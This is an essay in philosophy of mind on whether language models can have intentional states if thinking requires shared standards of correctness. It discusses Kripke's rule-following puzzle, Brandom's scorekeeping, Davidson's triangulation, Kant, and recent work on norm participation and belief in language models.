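# Can a system trained on text have intentional states if thinking requires shared standards of correctness?

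## Intentional states, correctness and systems trained on text

A teacher asks a pupil what the capital of France is, and the pupil answers that it is Paris. A language model, a computer system that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of text, gives the same answer. Most people would conclude that the pupil thinks that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers disagree about whether the model thinks so too, partly because they disagree about what thinking is. On one influential view, anyone who thinks something must be subject to a standard of correctness that applies equally to everyone else who thinks the same thing. If that view is right, a correct answer is not enough to show that the model thinks that Paris is the capital, because such a standard must also apply to the model.

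The two answers have a lot in common. Leighton uses this sentence as an example in *Do LLMs Speak?*. When a model produces it, people plan journeys based on it. It licenses the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out the conclusion that Lyon is the capital, and the model will adjust its output if a user challenges it. Leighton nevertheless assumes that the model has no beliefs. To judge whether that is so, we need to know what a belief is and what would make it true that something has one.

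### Aboutness and correctness

An intentional state is a state that is about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest thing to a synonym for the technical term. Beliefs are intentional states, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds desires, imaginings, regrets, memories and perceptions. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention to catch a train is an intentional state, but so is a belief that it is raining, which involves no plan to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to the picture of the mind as a bow that can aim at different targets. An intentional state can be about something very remote, as when someone thinks about dinosaurs, or something that does not exist, as when a reader admires Sherlock Holmes. By contrast, Cleopatra can kiss Caesar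 only if Caesar exists.

The content of a state is what it represents. In reports of belief, it usually follows the word "that", as in "the pupil believes *that Paris is the capital of France*". Someone else might regret that Paris is the capital of France, so different kinds of state can share a content. Content also determines when a state is correct or, for a desire or an intention, when it is satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of the belief that the cat is on the mat, which is correct if the cat is on the mat and incorrect if the cat is on the roof. The correctness condition of a thought or statement is what must be the case for it to be correct. For a belief, the condition is that what the person believes is true.

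Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates how beliefs differ from desires and intentions. If a shopper's purchases do not match the list, the shopper has made a mistake. If a detective follows the shopper and writes down each purchase, and that list does not match what is in the bag, the detective has to correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's.

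A state has a correctness condition only if it can be wrong, and explaining how it can be wrong is harder than it looks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a frog with a neural state that usually occurs in response to flies but occasionally in response to bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog would never make a mistake. A theory of content therefore needs something besides causes to explain why responding to a bee is an error.

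Philosophers mostly agree that content sorts things into correct and incorrect, but they disagree about whether this sorting is itself a norm, meaning a standard that makes a performance right or wrong rather than usual or unusual. If most of a class writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answer is usual in that class but still wrong. Some philosophers hold that meaning or thinking something puts a person under an obligation, for instance not to apply "capital of Australia" to Sydney. Others reply that "correct" here means only "true", and that any duty to believe truths has some other source.

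### Three questions about one sentence

People who ask whether a language model thinks that Paris is the capital of France may be asking whether the sentence on the screen means anything, whether the system that produced it has states with content, as the pupil does, or whether the system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it. The second question is the subject here. The other two are discussed only where someone's answer to them bears on it.

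Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Someone who answers a question that mentions Jackson Heights implicitly believes that the name refers to a neighborhood in Queens, and intends to communicate something they believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has neither the belief nor the intention. Leighton replies that maps, diagrams and written inscriptions have no minds either, yet people draw inferences from them and assess them for accuracy.

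Even if Leighton is right that the output is meaningful, it does not follow that the model has thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a form of words has content if it does its job by mapping onto some state of affairs. A model's words might meet this condition whether or not the model performs the mapping intentionally, so the theory cannot justify crediting the model with mental properties. The inference also fails in the other direction, since an animal that produces no sentences may have states that are about its surroundings. Leighton notes that critics make a related mistake when they move from the claim that models lack communicative intentions to the much stronger claim that nothing the models produce is about anything.

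Consciousness is harder to set aside, because some philosophers think mental states depend on it. John Searle holds that a state must be available to consciousness to count as mental at all, and Galen Strawson holds that conscious experience is the mark of the mental. Anyone who agrees with them will want to settle the question about consciousness before the question about content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* treats it as an open issue whether either depends on the other. But the demand for shared standards concerns correctness, and one can examine it without first deciding what has experiences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, which it grants to language models, from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. It also denies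 that the models have unified beliefs, so one can accept that they have this capacity without accepting that they have thoughts.

To judge whether a system has states with content, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Interpretationists ask for less. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. They then inferred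 a single number from some of the outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of how often they ranked cases in the right order, where chance would score 0.5. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models in such settings, but they leave open whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. For an interpretationist, the result is close to direct evidence of belief. It is weaker evidence for someone who thinks that belief involves answering to a standard, because a thermostat can also be predicted from one number, and few people would say that a thermostat is obliged to get the temperature right. The result is still relevant to that view, since it shows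 that the models' outputs are coherent.

### Maps, concepts and borrowed content

Some states have content without being thoughts in the relevant sense. An animal that finds its way home by an unfamiliar route may be relying on an internal map, which can be wrong, for example if someone has moved the nest. Such a map represents the animal's surroundings and has a simple correctness condition. Conceptual thought requires more, because its parts are concepts that a thinker can recombine and reason with. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, and anyone who thinks that Paris is the capital of France can conclude that France has a capital. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, and John McDowell is skeptical that there is a separate, nonconceptual kind of content. But those who say that thought requires shared norms usually mean only conceptual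 thought, so the animal's map is not a counterexample to their claim.

By the same reasoning, a map inside a neural network would not show that the network meets the requirement. Researchers found a good example of such a map in Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board off the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner count this as a world model in a minimal sense, but they note later work which suggests that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules. Even on the generous reading, the experiments support no more than something like the animal's map.

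Philosophers also distinguish derived from original content. A road sign with an arrow and the word "Paris" has derived content, since it is about Paris only because people use and read it that way. Original content does not depend on anyone else's use or interpretation, and the pupil's belief is usually thought to have it. An atlas that lists Paris as the capital of France has derived content but no beliefs. Much of the argument over language models is about whether they have only derived content, as the atlas does, or also have beliefs with original content, as the pupil does.

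Content is derived if it would disappear without someone else to use or interpret the thing that has it. A model's content might or might not depend on other people in this way, so it is not necessarily derived just because it all came from human writers. The pupil also learned the word "Paris", and the fact about France, from other people. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between original and derived content. In his view, even the original content of human minds is a product of natural selection, in which case the atlas and the pupil differ less than they seem to.

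### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it will give "be" a high probability. To produce a whole answer, the system selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

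Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the network over text from websites, books, articles and other sources, often trillions of words. A program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting network is good at continuing a text plausibly but bad at following instructions. If asked for the capital of France, it might well continue with another quiz question.

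Developers therefore train the model further, first on sample conversations and then on feedback. Feedback training makes the model more likely to give answers that score highly. People may score answers by ranking them, and in mathematics and programming a program can often check an answer against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how, for more open-ended tasks, a second language model can grade each answer against a list of written criteria and combine the grades into a single number. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, the general method behind feedback training, to get its reasoning models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One of the main points in dispute is whether any of this teaches a model a norm or only which answers tend to score well.

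This description can lead to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens must do nothing except predict tokens. Natural selection favored organisms that left more offspring, but the organisms it produced do much more than reproduce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to this fallacy when they argue that a model trained entirely to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about how tokens correlate. The objection does not apply to their separate argument, which is based on differences between how models and people process language.

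"Trained on text" no longer fully describes many current systems. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 included more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and data on which answers people or other evaluators preferred. Anthropic (2026) also describes models that act as agents, running code and using websites. Such a model can look up the capital of France instead of relying on its training. An argument that assumes a system has had contact only with text therefore applies to fewer and fewer of the systems in use. However, images and search engines do not obviously put a system under a standard that it shares with others, so the question of whether it can have intentional states remains.

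### The shared-norm condition

Under the shared-norm condition, a state is a conceptual thought only if it is subject to standards that apply to anyone who thinks the same thing. Its defenders argue, roughly, that if a thinker's only standard were whatever seemed right to them, they could never be mistaken. There are four main positions on what the condition implies for language models.

One answer is that systems trained on text do not meet this condition for thinking because they do not take part in shared standards of correctness. Many who hold this view draw on Robert Brandom, who argues that anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment they must answer for and needs an entitlement, or right, to make it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people assess what models produce, but that the models do not themselves undertake commitments or keep track of anyone else's. *A Categorical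 Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that people use models within practices governed by norms, but that the models take no part in those practices. On this view, a model can conform to a norm by producing what it requires without following the norm.

The opposing position accepts that thinking requires shared standards of correctness but holds that systems trained on text can meet this condition. *A Categorical Analysis* attributes such a view to Gubelmann, who argues that feedback training brings models into some norm-governed linguistic practices.

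A third group holds that what the models produce has content, much as maps and inscriptions do, but that there is no thinker behind it. Leighton defends a version of this view in which models respond to norms without owning them, because they do not treat their claims as commitments for which someone could hold them accountable.

The remaining position denies that thinking requires shared standards of correctness. Its supporters hold that a state can instead get its content from the function it acquired through evolution or learning. They may still doubt that language models think, but they will look for the answer in what the models' internal states do and how they came to do it.

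## The argument that thought requires shared norms

A pupil who writes that 7 and 5 make 13 has made a mistake, however confident the pupil feels. Philosophers who accept the shared-norm condition try to explain what makes this a mistake, and they conclude that the explanation has to mention people other than the pupil. Their argument has four steps:

1. A thought has a correctness condition, which can differ from what the thinker is inclined to say.
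2. Nothing about the thinker alone fixes that condition.
3. A practice in which people assess one another's performances does fix it.
4. So a thinker answers to a standard that applies to anyone who thinks the same thing.

No philosopher gives the argument in exactly this form. The best-known defense of step 2 comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule. Robert Brandom and Donald Davidson give different accounts of what other people contribute, the subject of step 3. The link in step 4 between being right about something and being right for everyone goes back to Immanuel Kant.

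Step 1 is the least controversial. The worry about a thinker for whom whatever seems right is right comes from Wittgenstein, who concluded that such a person could not talk about "right" at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers accept that words have conditions of correct use whether they hope to explain meaning in more basic terms or think no such explanation will work.

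### Plus and quus

Kripke defends step 2 with an odd piece of arithmetic. Imagine someone who has added many numbers, all of them smaller than 57, and who now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A skeptic objects that, given what this person has always meant by "plus", the right answer is 5. The skeptic's suggestion is that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, "quus", which works like this:

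x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The skeptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, an answer can be correct as arithmetic or correct given what the speaker means by a symbol. The skeptic is asking only about the second kind of correctness. If the person meant quus by the symbol, "125" was the wrong answer in that sense.

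Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the skeptic allows any fact about the person's behavior or mind to count. The skeptic also assumes that the person's memory is perfect. The puzzle is therefore about which fact makes it true that the person meant plus, not about how anyone could find out what the person meant. Even someone who knew everything about the person would have to identify that fact.

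Even a complete list of the person's past answers fits both plus and quus, because every sum so far has involved numbers below 57, for which the two give the same results.

The skeptic can also challenge the reply that the person learned a procedure rather than a list of answers. To add 68 and 57, you can count out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push them together, and count the result. But the person has applied the word "count" to only a limited number of heaps, so perhaps they have always meant "quount" by it. To quount a heap is to count it in the normal way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps and one of those had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A further rule to explain "count" would contain words that the skeptic could reinterpret too. A mental picture of two heaps coming together has the same problem, because a person can interpret it in more than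 one way.

The person's dispositions rule out quus as Kripke first defines it, but not every function like it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked for 68 + 57 last year, whereas someone who meant quus would have answered 5. But some numbers are so long that nobody could read them in a lifetime, so the skeptic can define a function that agrees with plus for all the numbers the person could ever add and gives 5 for anything larger. The person's dispositions fit that function as well as they fit plus.

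Simon Blackburn replied that a glass has dispositions it could never display. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing what kind of thing it is, while a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. That person's answers would be poor evidence of what an ordinary person is disposed to say. Kripke thought we have no idea what such a person would do, and that they might go insane. If we stipulate that the person still intends to add, we assume what we set out to explain.

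Mistakes cause another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if he means whatever function matches his dispositions, he means some other function and gets it right. Jared Warren tries to avoid this by counting only the answers people are stably disposed to give in normal conditions, when they are clearheaded and nothing is interfering with their thinking. But a clearheaded person who answers 125 might still mean quus and be making a mistake. To rule this out, it seems we would have to include in the definition of normal conditions that the person means plus.

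Kripke thought that almost all the objections to explaining meaning by dispositions came down to one. A disposition determines what a person *will* say, but the meaning of "plus" has to determine what the person *should* say.

Most people will feel that plus is a more natural thing to mean than quus, and David Lewis built a theory on this feeling. He proposed that when a word's use leaves several candidates for its meaning, the word means the most natural one. On his view, quus is less natural than plus because its definition contains an "or". Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. But if Lewis is right, step 2 can be true without a practice being necessary, because naturalness is not a fact about the thinker. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that only a practice can supply what the thinker lacks.

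Kripke's argument is weakest against the reply that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, which no other facts explain. He calls this reply desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could determine the answers to endlessly many sums. Crispin Wright responds that ordinary intentions also cover endlessly many cases. A landowner's single intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses, for example, applies to any number of trespassers. So Kripke has a strong case that past behavior, inner instructions and dispositions do not determine what counts as correct, but a much weaker case that nothing about the thinker does.

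### The same puzzle for a neural network

Boghossian observed that Kripke's argument depends on the nature of content, not on what kind of thing has it, so we can ask the skeptic's question about a neural network. Suppose developers train a small network only on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. A program adjusts the weights until the network gives the listed answer for all 3,249 pairs, and then someone enters 68 + 57.

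The training examples fit plus and quus equally well. So does the program's measure of error, because it compares the network's answers with the list, which stops at 56 + 56. If the network outputs 5, the developers will call this an error because they wanted it to add, but nothing in the 3,249 examples makes 5 the wrong answer.

Researchers might find a group of units in the network that adds the final digits and another that carries the one. This would tell them a great deal about how the network works and give them good reason to predict that it will output 125. But the skeptic can treat this mechanism the same way as the marbles. To describe the units as carrying the one, researchers have to interpret their activity as standing for digits. They could instead say that the activity stands for digits only when the numbers are below some limit, which would also fit everything the units have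 done so far.

Kripke makes a similar point about calculating machines. When a gear slips and a machine gives the wrong sum, we call this a malfunction because we know what the machine's designer intended. If the designer had intended something else, the same slip could have been part of the machine's normal operation.

Researchers can copy a network and test it on as many sums as they like, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose the network gives the right answers for numbers of up to twelve digits but starts to give wrong ones for longer numbers. One researcher says that it adds but makes mistakes with long numbers, while another says that it flawlessly computes a function that differs from addition after twelve digits. They agree about all of its outputs, so further tests will not settle which of them is right.

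The developers could settle whether the network computes addition or quaddition by saying what they wanted it to do. In that case the standard comes from the developers, and the network's content is derived. But the skeptic can also ask what makes it true that the developers meant addition and not quaddition. So Kripke's puzzle does not show that a network is worse off than a person, because a person considered alone faces the same problem. A critic who thinks people have thoughts and networks do not must find some other difference between them.

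### Rules and regularities

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom develops two general objections from Wittgenstein's discussion. One is to regulism, his name for the view that a performance is correct if it follows an explicit rule, meaning one that someone could put into words. But people can apply rules correctly or incorrectly. In *Rules in Context* (1989), Fultner imagines that Claire tells Roger to do the dishes, and Roger goes down to his pottery studio and starts making plates. Claire could give him a further rule about how to understand her order, but he would have to apply that rule too. If every correct application required another rule, nobody could begin to apply one correctly. So at some point people must be able to apply a rule correctly or incorrectly without another explicit rule that tells them how.

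Regularism, Brandom's other target, is the view that to act correctly is just to continue a regular pattern. It avoids the regress, because a pattern in someone's behavior can exist without anyone interpreting it. But any finite series of actions fits many patterns. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but, on reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil has broken one pattern and continued another, adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Whatever the pupil writes next will continue *some* pattern. The pupil can make a mistake only if there is one pattern the pupil ought to continue, and the pupil's behavior does not determine which one that is.

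Both objections count against quick arguments that language models follow norms. Developers often give a model written instructions, and its outputs are highly regular. But if Brandom is right, neither instructions nor regularity is enough to show that a model, or a person, is following a norm.

Wittgenstein responded to the regress by arguing that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, explains how this fits with the idea that meaning depends on use. Chess is defined by its rules, but it has those rules only because people play by them. They could have used the same pieces for a different game. Child argues that the meaning of "not" likewise depends on the rules for using it, which are its rules because people follow them.

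Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss think Wittgenstein abandoned the idea that speakers follow rules of meaning. Child thinks Wittgenstein abandoned only the idea that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. If Child is right, people's practice can determine what is correct before anyone has written down a rule. Defenders of the argument must then explain why the practice has to involve more than one person.

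### What other people contribute

Kripke's own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to ask when people are justified in saying that someone means plus, and what they gain by saying it, rather than keep looking for a fact that makes someone mean plus. Suppose a customer gives a grocer a slip asking for five red apples and the grocer counts out five. If the grocer's responses agree with other people's often enough, those people are justified in saying that he means five by "five", and they know that they can do business with him. If his responses become bizarre, they lose that justification.

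If someone who has been alone on an island since birth confidently calls a blue object "green", there is no one to object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke concludes that the idea of being guided by a rule does not apply to one person considered in isolation. This does not rule out a castaway following rules, because we can judge the castaway by our own standards. In Kripke's view, doing so amounts to taking the castaway into our community.

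This standard is fairly easy for a language model to meet. Kripke requires that a person's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and that any wrong answers not be too strange. If that were enough, a model that was good at arithmetic would qualify. Other accounts require more. John Haugeland, for example, traces norms to creatures that conform to one another's behavior and censure those that do not.

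Brandom's account is more demanding still. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and its squawks will agree with our judgments about color. Brandom denies that the parrot has said or thought that anything is red, because it does not grasp that red things are colored or that they are not green. To make a claim, a speaker must be able to tell what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out (its inferential role).

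According to Brandom, speakers learn inferential roles by keeping score on one another. Suppose Ana tells Ben that the museum is closed on Mondays. Ben treats Ana as committed to this claim and to its consequences, such as that they cannot see the paintings next Monday. He also treats her as no longer entitled to say that the museum is open every day. If he asks how she knows and she says she read it on the door, he will treat her as entitled to her claim. He can then repeat it to others and refer anyone who doubts it to Ana. Ana keeps score on Ben in the same way. The changes that her claim ought to make to the score determine what she has said.

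The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brandom as explaining what words mean in terms of what people should and may do, with these obligations and permissions existing because people treat one another as having them. He does not try to explain commitments in purely physical terms. The encyclopedia also raises a doubt about whether his account answers Kripke's skeptic. People have corrected one another's sums only a finite number of times, and all of those corrections fit both a practice of holding people to plus and a practice of holding them to quus.

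Brandom could reply that his account is about what people are really committed to, not just the corrections they have made so far. But then the practice has norms that go beyond everything people have done, and Brandom has not explained those norms in non-normative terms. Someone who thinks it is a basic fact about a person that she means addition by "plus" will ask why a practice can have an unexplained norm if a single thinker cannot.

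Davidson brings in a second person for another reason. He thinks nobody could have the idea of a mistake on their own. He pictures a triangle with two people and an object at its corners. When a girl says "dog" as a dog walks past, her response has many causes, including the dog, the light entering her eyes and the activity in her optic nerve. If we consider her alone, we cannot say which of them she is responding to. If a second person responds both to the dog and to what the girl says, we have a reason to choose the dog, because it is the cause their responses have in common. The two can also disagree. If the girl says "dog" and her companion says "fox", one of them must be wrong, and they can take a closer look.

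Davidson thought that you can have beliefs only if you understand that a belief can be false, and that this understanding comes from communication. He argued that you could not get it alone from being surprised, for instance by falling through ice that looked solid, because being surprised already involves noticing that you were wrong. This argument is convincing only if we accept that a creature must have the concept of a mistake before it can be mistaken. An animal that looks for its nest in the wrong place seems to be mistaken whether or not it has that concept.

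Even if Davidson's argument works, it does not fully support step 4. Claudine Verheggen, who has developed the argument further, distinguishes two views of what having a first language requires. One is that your words must mean what some community means by them. The other, which she defends, is that you must have used at least some of your words to communicate with someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Davidson's view language does not require shared standards of correctness. Two people who use "dog" in different ways can work out what the other means and argue about whether the animal in front of them is a dog. To do this they need each other and the animal, but not a common rule for using the word.

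### Whole communities can be wrong

A whole community can be wrong. People once agreed that the sun went around the earth and would have corrected a child who denied it, but this practice did not make their belief true. Yet if a practice of assessment determines what is correct, it seems that whatever the whole community accepts must be correct. Unless defenders of shared norms can explain how a community can be wrong, their view allows for mistakes by individuals but not by the whole community.

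Blackburn objects to Kripke that a community has a finite number of dispositions, just as a person does, so the skeptic can ask whether the community means addition by "plus" or a function that gives 5 for enormous numbers. And if whatever seems right to an isolated person is right, then whatever seems right to an isolated community should be right too. Fultner argues that this also undermines Kripke's account of individuals. In Kripke's solution, neighbors can correct an individual, but no standard applies to the community as a whole. If the neighbors' corrections cannot themselves be right or wrong, they show only that most people disagree with the person.

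Kripke anticipated part of this. He denied that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, the answer nearly everyone would give. Such a theory, he said, would be a dispositional theory for communities and would have some of the same faults as the theory for individuals. His solution concerns when we may say that someone means plus, and it does not explain what makes 125 the right answer. He therefore avoids the charge that he makes the majority infallible, but he also gives no support to step 3, which is a claim about what fixes correctness.

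Kant connected objectivity with agreement in a way that does not depend on what most people think. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), he distinguishes judgments of perception, which are valid only for the person who makes them, from judgments of experience, which are about objects. You make a judgment of perception if you say that the stone becomes warm when the sun shines on it. If you say that the sun *warms* the stone, you add the concept of a cause. You then claim that the warmth has to follow from the sunshine, and you expect anyone else in the same circumstances to judge the same way.

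Kant concludes that objective validity and necessary validity for everyone are the same thing. Judgments that agree with the same object must also agree with one another. And if everyone must agree with a judgment, there has to be a reason, which Kant finds in the single object they are all judging.

The argument does not depend on whether people actually agree. Kant says that the remark about the sun and the stone is still only a judgment of perception, however often he and others have observed the same thing. The concept of a cause makes the difference, and he thinks this concept comes from the understanding and not from experience. The argument also does not require a thinker to have met anyone else. Kant therefore supports the idea that standards of correctness apply to everyone, but not the idea that a practice creates them.

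This shows that step 4 can mean two things. In a weak sense, it follows almost directly from step 1. If two people both think that the stone is warm, their thoughts have the same content and therefore the same correctness condition, even if they live a thousand years apart. In a stronger sense, it means that the standard exists because of a practice and that a thinker must take part in that practice. Only the stronger claim could disqualify a language model for not taking part. To establish it, a defender needs steps 2 and 3, the extra premise that only a practice can fix the standard, and a reason to think that people outside the practice cannot borrow the standard from those inside it.

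Brandom tries to defend a social account of correctness on which a whole community can be wrong. He argues that no community's verdict settles what is correct, because only individual members keep score, and each of them distinguishes what someone accepts from what is correct. Suppose a walker picks a death cap and says that it is safe to eat. A companion who recognizes the species will say that the walker believes *of a deadly mushroom* that it is safe. The companion will also treat the walker as committed to consequences that the walker would reject, such as that it is safe to eat a death cap. Either of them can apply the same distinction to an expert, to themselves or to everybody at once, so they can coherently say that everyone thinks this mushroom is safe and everyone is wrong.

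On this account, all speakers share the distinction between being correct and seeming correct, though they may disagree completely about what falls on each side of it. This is a good answer to the charge that a social account of norms must make the majority infallible, but it explains less well what makes one speaker right and another wrong. Each speaker draws the distinction from their own point of view, and Brandom does not think there is a neutral one for checking the results. In the case of the mushroom, the obvious answer is that it is poisonous, whatever anyone says. But if the fact that it is poisonous can make a whole community wrong, it is not clear why it could not also make a solitary person wrong. Brandom has to answer that a solitary person could not have a belief about the mushroom at all, and this depends on his claim that content itself comes from scorekeeping.

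### Where the four positions disagree

People who think text-trained systems fail the shared-norm condition accept all four steps, with step 4 in its strong sense, and add the premise that these systems take no part in the practice. People who think such systems can meet the condition may accept the same four steps and deny only that premise.

All four steps are also compatible with the view that the models' words have content although the models have no thoughts. On this view, human practice gives a sentence its correctness condition, as in step 3, and the sentence keeps that condition when a machine produces it. Step 4 is about thinkers, so it does not apply to a system that produces sentences without thinking. Child leaves open the related question of whether the meanings of words could depend on rules even if someone can grasp and use those words without following the rules.

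People who think thought does not require shared norms reject the argument at different points. Many deny step 2, for instance by appealing to a state's function. Individualists hold that one person can have a practice alone, and anti-normativists deny that a correctness condition puts a thinker under any obligation. Those who appeal to functions could instead accept step 2, because a function that comes from evolution depends on a creature's ancestors and their surroundings and so is arguably not a fact about the creature alone. They would then reject the extra premise that only a practice can fix the standard.

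## The case that text-trained systems do not meet the condition

Philosophers who think that language models fail the shared-norm condition accept that a model's outputs usually fit the norms for using words, but they deny that the model responds to those norms as standards it has to meet. In their view, a model is like a car with a speed limiter, which conforms to the speed limit without following it. This claim needs an argument because a language model, unlike the car, can explain what speed limits are for.

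### "There is a tiger"

The computational linguist Schlangen gave an early version of this argument in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022). Schlangen argued that linking words to pictures is not enough to grasp language, because speakers also have to answer to standards for making such links correctly. This was a reply to the many researchers at the time who thought that models had a poor grasp of language because they had learned only from text, and that pictures or video would help.

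Suppose you look past a friend and say, "There is a tiger." Your belief that there is a tiger explains the remark better than the presence of a tiger does, since you may have only glimpsed a large tabby cat. What you saw led to the belief, and the belief led to the remark. People who know how situations, beliefs and utterances usually connect can reason backward from what you said to what you believe, and from there to what is probably behind your friend.

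Schlangen then asks what holds the chain together. People who see a tiger do not always say so, and if they merely tended to say so, there would be nothing wrong with saying something else. He proposes that each link contains an "ought":

- If you see something that looks like a tiger, you ought to believe that there is a tiger.
- Anyone who holds that belief ought also to accept its consequences, for instance that a mammal, and so a living thing, is present.
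- If you believe that there is a tiger and want to tell someone so in English, you ought to say "There is a tiger."

This explains why people correct one another even when they have understood. If you pronounce "tiger" as a German would, your friend will know what you mean but may still tell you how to pronounce it. If your friend thinks the animal is a leopard, they can say that leopards have spots and tigers have stripes. You can reply that the animal does have stripes, or you can challenge your friend's authority to correct you.

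A program that learns to put the caption "tiger" on pictures of tigers takes no part in these arguments. Schlangen calls this norm conformance and distinguishes it from norm participation, which involves treating norms as possible reasons for acting that people can offer, ask for and challenge. Schlangen claims that meaningful language use requires participation, whereas developers train AI models for conformance.

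Schlangen rejects the objection that the difference would disappear if a model were perfectly accurate and so never needed correcting. In Schlangen's view, the objection assumes that there is a single correct set of norms and that the training data contain it. But gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds, and in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, although a botanist would have called it a fruit. A larger collection of labeled tomatoes would not have settled the case, because the dispute was about which way of labeling them should count. This is a good reason to think that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that a system could never learn to take part in such a dispute.

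Schlangen's paper opens with a test of OpenAI's GPT-3, then two years old. The model gave sensible answers when asked to describe the colors green and red. But when the questioner held two objects up to the screen and asked which one was green, it repeated its description of green word for word. Schlangen called the test "profoundly unfair" because the model could receive only typed text. Many current systems accept images and would have no trouble with the question, but this does not damage the argument, because Schlangen never thought that images would be enough.

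Another of Schlangen's observations has dated in a more important way. In 2022 he said that language systems were not built for the exchanges in which people ask for reasons and clear up misunderstandings. He thought a system would go some way toward more meaningful language use if it kept to a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections. Even critics of chatbots accept that they now often give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. If participation consists of making these moves, the systems have come much closer to it. But better conversation does not answer Schlangen's other objection, that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of its commitments, so the organization that deploys it has to take responsibility for them.

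### Likely words and good reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, whose work influenced both Brandom and Schlangen, wrote that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that language models cannot at present enter this space. Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends the article's argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. Both papers accept that a model's outputs may be indistinguishable from a competent speaker's, but argue that the norms a model has mastered concern which words tend to occur together, and that these differ in kind from norms about what follows from what.

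Many people have written that a goldfish has a memory of three seconds, which is false. During pretraining, "three seconds" is the right continuation wherever an author wrote it, and the training program adjusts the model toward it. Someone following norms of inference who learns that a goldfish can remember for weeks where to find food must give up the three-second claim, however many people repeat it. Norms of inference can therefore conflict with the statistical norm of predicting what people wrote, and when they do, pretraining enforces the statistical norm.

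If the difference is one of kind, getting better at prediction does not bring a model any closer to following norms of inference. Sambrotta therefore rejects the comparison of chatbots to young children who have only partly learned the norms of assertion, because a chatbot has mastered the wrong norms. This argument extends Brandom's objection against regularism to a model's outputs.

The article also compares how people and models learn. A teacher who marks a pupil's sentence wrong classifies it, but she also treats it as a claim that the pupil must now defend or correct. According to the article, feedback training introduces some correction, but what the model acquires is still a set of probabilities.

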